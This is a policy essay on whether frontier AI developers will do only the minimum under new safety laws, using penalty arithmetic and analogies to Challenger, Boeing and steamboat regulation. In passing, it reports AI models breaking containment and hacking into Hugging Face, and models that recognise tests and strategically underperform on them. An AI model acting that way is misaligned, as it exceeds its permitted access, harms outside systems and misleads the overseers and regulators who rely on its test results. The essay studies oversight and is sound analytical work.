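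Whether the moat exists depends on whether the cost of monitoring is fixed or rises with the amount of computing. Suppose the staff and software cost $50 million a year, however much a company trains. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, and 10% for one with $500 million. If the cost instead rises with computing, a small developer pays proportionately less and the large developer's advantage shrinks. OpenAI's safeguards seem to involve both kinds of cost, since the company mentioned substantial engineering work as well as computing power.

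SB 53's main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If California extended those duties to training and kept the threshold, a start-up would have no new duties. The extra burden would fall on OpenAI's largest competitors, several of which are richer than OpenAI. Kimura's warning would become much more serious if lawmakers lowered the threshold, so it would be revealing to know whether OpenAI wants a lower one.

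### The call for a slowdown and the White House accord

In mid-September 2026, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trump replied that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers".

A call like this is not binding. A company can ask for a general slowdown and keep training at full speed until one is agreed, and it can defend that choice with the argument Anthropic used when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI did stop its most advanced training a few days later, but only to fix a containment failure. The call still has some value as evidence, because an executive who has said publicly that development is moving too fast will find it harder to tell Congress later that a binding limit is unnecessary.

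Two weeks later Trump invited the companies to lunch, and on 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to stop their systems from hacking into others "in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

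*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. The accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. KQED reports that investors and founders at a San Francisco technology festival in October were delighted with the government's hands-off approach.

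The accord goes further than the 2023 White House commitments by naming outside auditing as a regular control. The value of these audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. If each company hires its own, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's before the experiment. The accord could also gain some legal force indirectly. In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing, and a company that signed the accord and then skipped the audits might face a similar accusation.

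The government has since set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. At its first meeting in October, it commissioned a report on AI risk and asked an official to create a way to report incidents. Those steps could lead to binding requirements, but so far they impose no duties on developers.

### Why would a developer ask for regulation?

The simplest explanation is that the companies' leaders believe what they say. Amodei and Altman warned of catastrophic risks before their companies made much money, and people who expect a disaster would want rules to prevent it. A leader who believes this but fears being overtaken also has good reason to prefer a law to a voluntary pause.

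If that is the main motive, a company should support rules that burden it more than they burden its rivals, and keep supporting them after public attention fades. Anthropic has the better record. It endorsed SB 53 and opposed the ten-year ban on state laws when it was under little pressure to do either, but it also asked Wiener to remove the state's strongest enforcement powers from SB 1047. OpenAI's record suggests less steady conviction. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but the next year his company opposed a much milder bill in California.

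OpenAI may instead have been trying to repair its reputation. It asked for a stronger law a month after an embarrassing failure, and less than three weeks after 15 attorneys general had written to it. The call for a slowdown and the accord came in the same bad autumn. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A company with this motive would probably prefer broad statements to detailed duties, and lose interest when the pressure eases. Hashim expects developers to soften their opposition to regulation as they prepare for a Democratic Congress and perhaps a Democratic president. If he is right, some of the change is political calculation. But the timing alone cannot show that OpenAI was protecting its reputation, because an accident can also change people's minds, and OpenAI learned something in July about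 how its models behave.

The most cynical explanation is that the large developers want rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may end up relying on the dominant companies for expertise, and so write rules that suit them. Hallas (2026) reports in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that some critics believe the real targets are companies that favour open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A duty to monitor how people use a model after release, or to withdraw it if it proves dangerous, for example, would be manageable for a company that runs the model on its own computers but nearly impossible for one that has given the weights away.

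A company that wanted a barrier would argue for low thresholds, expensive licences and duties of that kind, and would oppose exemptions for small firms. The enacted laws do not fit this pattern, since SB 53 and the revised RAISE Act exempt smaller developers from their main duties. OpenAI's request concerned training, a stage at which open-weight developers have as much control over their models as anyone else. Altman's 2023 licensing idea fits the theory better. The government approval that Hashim expects Congress to consider might also fit, depending on which models would need it.

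People who oppose regulation also accuse others of regulatory capture. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen used Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists to describe supporters of AI rules, with companies seeking protection from competitors as the bootleggers. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and he later paid for a campaign against state AI laws. If commercial interest is a reason to doubt Anthropic's arguments for regulation, it is also a reason to doubt Andreessen's arguments against it. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mostly about capture that would leave rules weak or missing. What happened to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act is closer to that than to the kind of capture Andreessen described.

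The charge may still be true, but anyone who makes it should meet Carpenter and Moss's standard by naming the provision that departs from the public interest and showing who asked for it.

Developers' responses to proposals in California may soon be a better test of their motives than their public statements are. In November 2026 the state unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and for independent monitors inside the laboratories. Both would burden the largest developers most and give outsiders some control over them, so supporting them would be a poor way to hold back start-ups and a burdensome way to improve a reputation. If a developer supported the proposals without trying to remove the power to shut it down, that would be good evidence that it meant what it said in September.

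## How far do the cases carry over to AI developers?

The forecast that AI developers will behave like firms in older industries rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms tend towards bare compliance when safety is costly, hard for outsiders to observe and lightly penalised.
2. AI developers face those conditions.
3. Nothing about AI developers offsets the pressure.
4. AI developers will therefore tend towards bare compliance.

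The premise about firms in general has good support. Plants in Gujarat polluted less once honest auditors were reporting on them, and German banks underestimated their risks when their own models were used to set how much capital they needed. But the premise describes a tendency, and famous scandals cannot show how strong that tendency is. There are also many exceptions. For example, sponsors eventually reported the results of almost two-thirds of clinical trials, even though the FDA had fined nobody for failing to report.

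Even a weak tendency could matter, because one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose only 30% of firms in this position do the minimum, and five developers decide independently. The chance that at least one does the minimum is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). In reality developers watch each other closely, so their decisions are not independent. Still, we can be more confident that the least careful developer will do the minimum than that the typical developer will.

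### Is safety costly and hard to observe?

Paperwork costs a frontier developer little. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. An extra 17% would hurt a small project, but €400,000 is 0.04% of the cost of a €1 billion training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also predicts that compliance will cost a small fraction of what the largest developers spend.

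Delay is much more expensive for AI developers. Trout argues that start-ups fear falling behind more than a rare disaster, because investors may abandon a company whose growth stalls. Competition still gives developers a reason to fix a chatbot that invents facts, because such a chatbot loses customers. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, so Trout expects developers to neglect it. Trout cites news reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but the survey measured opinion, not company spending.

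Outsiders can see little of this work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry one out. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models and might benefit from more auditing. But the Hugging Face break-in suggests they are right that the risks are hard to see, since OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

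### A fine against a week's delay

Whether penalties are light depends on which law applies. Take a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $960 million a week. Suppose its safety framework promises a test that would delay a new model by a week, costing 1% of that week's revenue, or about $10 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation in California or New York is $1 million. A developer that weighed only the expected penalty against the cost of delay would skip the test even if it were certain to be caught.

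The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion for the same developer.

| Chance of the maximum fine | Expected penalty, California or New York | Expected penalty, EU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5,000 | $7.5 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | $15 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $150 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.5 billion |

Under the European law, the developer should run the test if the chance of the fine is above about one in 150. Even a certain fine would not be reason enough to run it under the state laws.

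These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and if the European Commission imposed a tenth of it, the break-even chance of a fine would rise to about 7%. The cost of delay matters even more. If customers went to a rival and the developer lost the whole week's revenue, it would run the test only if it expected at least a 64% chance of the full European fine.

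The calculation also leaves out reputation. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes that a €1 million fine does not deter a firm with billions in profit, but that bad publicity may hurt some firms more than a fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds reputational damage to the fine, and we can do the same. If exposure cost our developer 0.5% of a year's revenue, or $250 million, the developer would run the test under the state laws once the chance of exposure passed 4%. Almost all of the deterrence would then come from its customers, provided they cared about a missed test.

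A large fine can stop a firm from breaking a rule without giving it any reason to serve the rule's purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that firms are tempted to avoid as much of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act as they can, while the Act's heavy penalties keep them within the letter of the law. If that is right, the Act should produce fewer violations than the state laws but a lot of bare compliance.

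It is also unclear whether a failure during testing has more than a 0.7% chance of leading to a European fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission might not open its investigations until January. People familiar with the matter think the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks, even though the Act exempts research. Some lawyers disagree, and if they are right, the chance of a fine is zero, so its size doesn't matter.

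### The argument from drift

Penalties have little effect on a developer that doesn't realise it is taking a risk. Barkett and colleagues, who make the fullest published comparison between older disasters and AI developers, think a developer could complete every safety process it has and still drift into a catastrophe, even if nobody weighed the risks against the benefits. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) had made a simpler version of this point, that shortcuts meant to be taken once can become habits.

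Barkett and colleagues use three disasters to illustrate the mechanisms of drift, and look for each mechanism at AI developers.

| Disaster | Main mechanisms | What they see at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Production pressure, and treating past success as proof of safety | Developers race each other, and each release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve |
| Three Mile Island | Structural secrecy | Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases, or may not influence them |
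| Boeing 737 MAX | Weakening oversight | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

The accident at Three Mile Island began when a relief valve stuck open. The operators saw contradictory readings and could not work out what was happening inside the reactor. Over the years, staff had become used to dealing with small faults without reporting or analysing them. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are in a worse position because their systems are even harder to understand. They also argue that the expertise needed to judge a frontier model comes from building one, so outside bodies fall further behind each year.

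They go too far when they suggest that the mechanisms appeared one at a time in the older cases and appear together only in AI, since all four were present at NASA before the *Challenger* disaster. Their point that AI developers have less experience is stronger. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had made 737s for five decades, while none of the frontier laboratories is much more than ten years old.

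Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which usually happens only after a failure, so the sample leaves out drift that ended harmlessly. An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a fault at all. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers much more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Researchers have resigned in protest and developers have rewritten their safety frameworks, but Barkett and colleagues accept that these could be signs of organisations learning as well as of drift.

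They suggest a way to tell learning from drift. Developers who are learning should revise their frameworks in response to new information about safety, while those who are drifting should revise them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. By this test, OpenAI's tighter containment after the break-in looks like learning, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause looks like drift, because competition was the main reason for it. But people barely notice when they are drifting, which doesn't fit a decision that Anthropic explained at length. The test may separate learning from responses to competitive pressure, but we can't use it to determine whether a developer under that pressure drifted or made a deliberate choice.

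### Steamboats, patent medicines and nuclear weapons

Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, compares laws rather than firms, setting California's vetoed SB 1047 beside early safety laws for other new technologies. In 1838 the US Congress required inspectors to check that steamboats had safe boilers and "suitable" lifeboats, but it defined neither term. In 1852 the *Henry Clay*, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked while racing a rival down the Hudson River, and at least 70 people died. Lindsey infers that an inspector had licensed the boat.

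Congress passed a more detailed law 33 days later but left local officials to enforce it. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress finally created a national inspection service in 1871.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 is a closer parallel to today's AI laws because it was partly a disclosure rule. It required honest labels, but in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not prohibit false claims about what a medicine could cure. A manufacturer could keep advertising a worthless cancer cure as long as it described the ingredients accurately. Large meatpackers opposed federal inspection at first, but came to support it after a scandal damaged trust in their products, provided that taxpayers paid.

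Lindsey also describes the opposite mistake, an overly strict law. In 1865 Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The law was written for heavy steam engines, but Parliament kept strict limits until 1896, when much lighter cars existed. A few chosen examples can't show how often early laws are too weak or too strict, but the steamboat case shows that a vague safety rule can leave firms free to do very little, and that lawmakers may fix it only after several disasters.

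The most common comparison is with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. According to these works, both technologies have peaceful and military uses and could do harm on a global scale. But AI is mostly software, which is hard to monitor, and it changes faster. Private companies lead its development, and there is no agreement about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

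Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike, but predicting how companies will behave does, so Hatz's defence of the analogy doesn't apply to the forecast we are testing here.

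### Reasons to expect more care from AI developers

The premise that nothing offsets the pressure is the weakest of the three. One difference is that the leaders of AI companies say their products could be catastrophic. Trout notes that in 2023 Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25%, and that Sam Altman described the worst case as "lights out" for humanity. Tobacco companies denied the dangers of their products, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how it took litigation to bring out what they knew. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "deny and delay" strategy in which industries called for more evidence until regulation was long overdue.

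An AI developer that has warned of catastrophe cannot easily deny the danger later. But its leaders may conclude that they must win the race because they trust themselves more than their rivals. The warnings therefore probably make developers more careful about what they study and publish, without slowing them down much.

Staff who can leave also have some influence, and California makes leaving easier by not enforcing clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board that had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, resigned. The miners at Upper Big Branch had no comparable power over Massey. But OpenAI's employees used theirs to bring Altman back, not to demand more caution. Several safety researchers, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, have since left OpenAI and criticised it publicly. Researchers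 who do this inform outsiders, but the company loses the people most likely to object next time.

There are also few frontier developers, so outsiders can watch each of them closely. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. No regulator could give that much attention to each of New York's 11,000 garages. But evaluators like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and a developer with something to hide can refuse it.

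Companies in a small industry also share a reputation. Trout expects that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage every developer, which gives careful companies a reason to police careless ones, as American nuclear operators did through INPO. But a shared reputation lets a careless company benefit from its rivals' caution, and American AI developers face no equivalent of the regulator that backed INPO.

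### Reasons to expect less care

Other differences make the older cases too reassuring as a guide to AI developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. Without a settled test, a developer can choose a convenient interpretation of its own rules, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that does more than the minimum also has a hard time proving it to customers.

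AI also changes very fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Past success is also weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the space shuttle. The shuttle flew repeatedly with much the same design, while a new AI model may have abilities that the previous one lacked. But speed can also help, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it within days, while airlines fly the same aircraft for decades.

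National rivalry probably also pushes AI developers to take less care. Boeing was competing with a European company, but few people thought America's survival depended on the 737 MAX. AI developers can tell lawmakers that any rule that slows them down will help China. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. But foreign governments can also push companies to take more care, as some did when they grounded the MAX before the United States did.

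The possible harm may also exceed everything a developer owns, which weakens the threat of liability, as in Shavell's model. Oil companies and nuclear operators face the same problem on a smaller scale. Trout thinks the race for market share matters more, and guesses that Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, compulsory insurance or larger reserves would not be enough to make developers careful.

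The last difference is that an AI model might learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, which has no real precedent in the older industries. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable models to be more likely to underperform strategically in tests. An honest developer could then run every required test, publish accurate results and still mislead the regulator about what its model can do. The results would mislead the developer too, so it has a reason to look for such behaviour. But the usual remedies of honest inspectors and heavier fines would not be enough, because inspectors would also be relying on the model's performance in tests.

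### What to watch for

The next few years should provide better evidence than any analogy, because several laws will start to produce a public record.

| What to watch | Evidence for bare compliance | Evidence for greater care |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to safety frameworks | Developers loosen them soon after a rival's release | Developers tighten or loosen them in response to new safety findings |
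| Incident reports in New York, from January 2027 | Developers report only what outsiders already know | Developers report hidden incidents, and near misses that the law does not cover |
| Audits in Illinois, from 2028 | Developers choose lenient auditors and narrow the scope | Developers give auditors deep access and publish unfavourable findings |
| Delayed releases | Developers delay only when under investigation | A developer holds back a finished model while rivals release theirs |
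| European enforcement | Developers rely on the research exemption and add safeguards only in Europe | Developers apply the same safeguards everywhere, including in internal tests |

A count of incident reports would be hard to interpret, since a low number could mean few incidents or little reporting. Comparing the reports with what outsiders discover would be more informative. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, and journalists and researchers separately find 10, four of which developers had also reported. That would suggest that developers report about 40% of incidents, out of a total of about 100. If developers had reported nine of the 10, the estimated share would be 90%. Both percentages would probably be too high, because incidents that harm someone outside the company are easier for outsiders to find and harder for the developer to keep quiet about.

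Evidence of drift would be different, and investigators would need internal records to see whether staff repeatedly noticed and accepted the same kind of fault. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing former employees' accounts with the dates of framework revisions and rivals' releases. If people who left different companies independently described standards slipping after each uneventful release, that would be fairly strong evidence of drift, although people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff.

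A few years without a disaster would tell us much less, just as 24 safe flights told NASA little about the shuttle.
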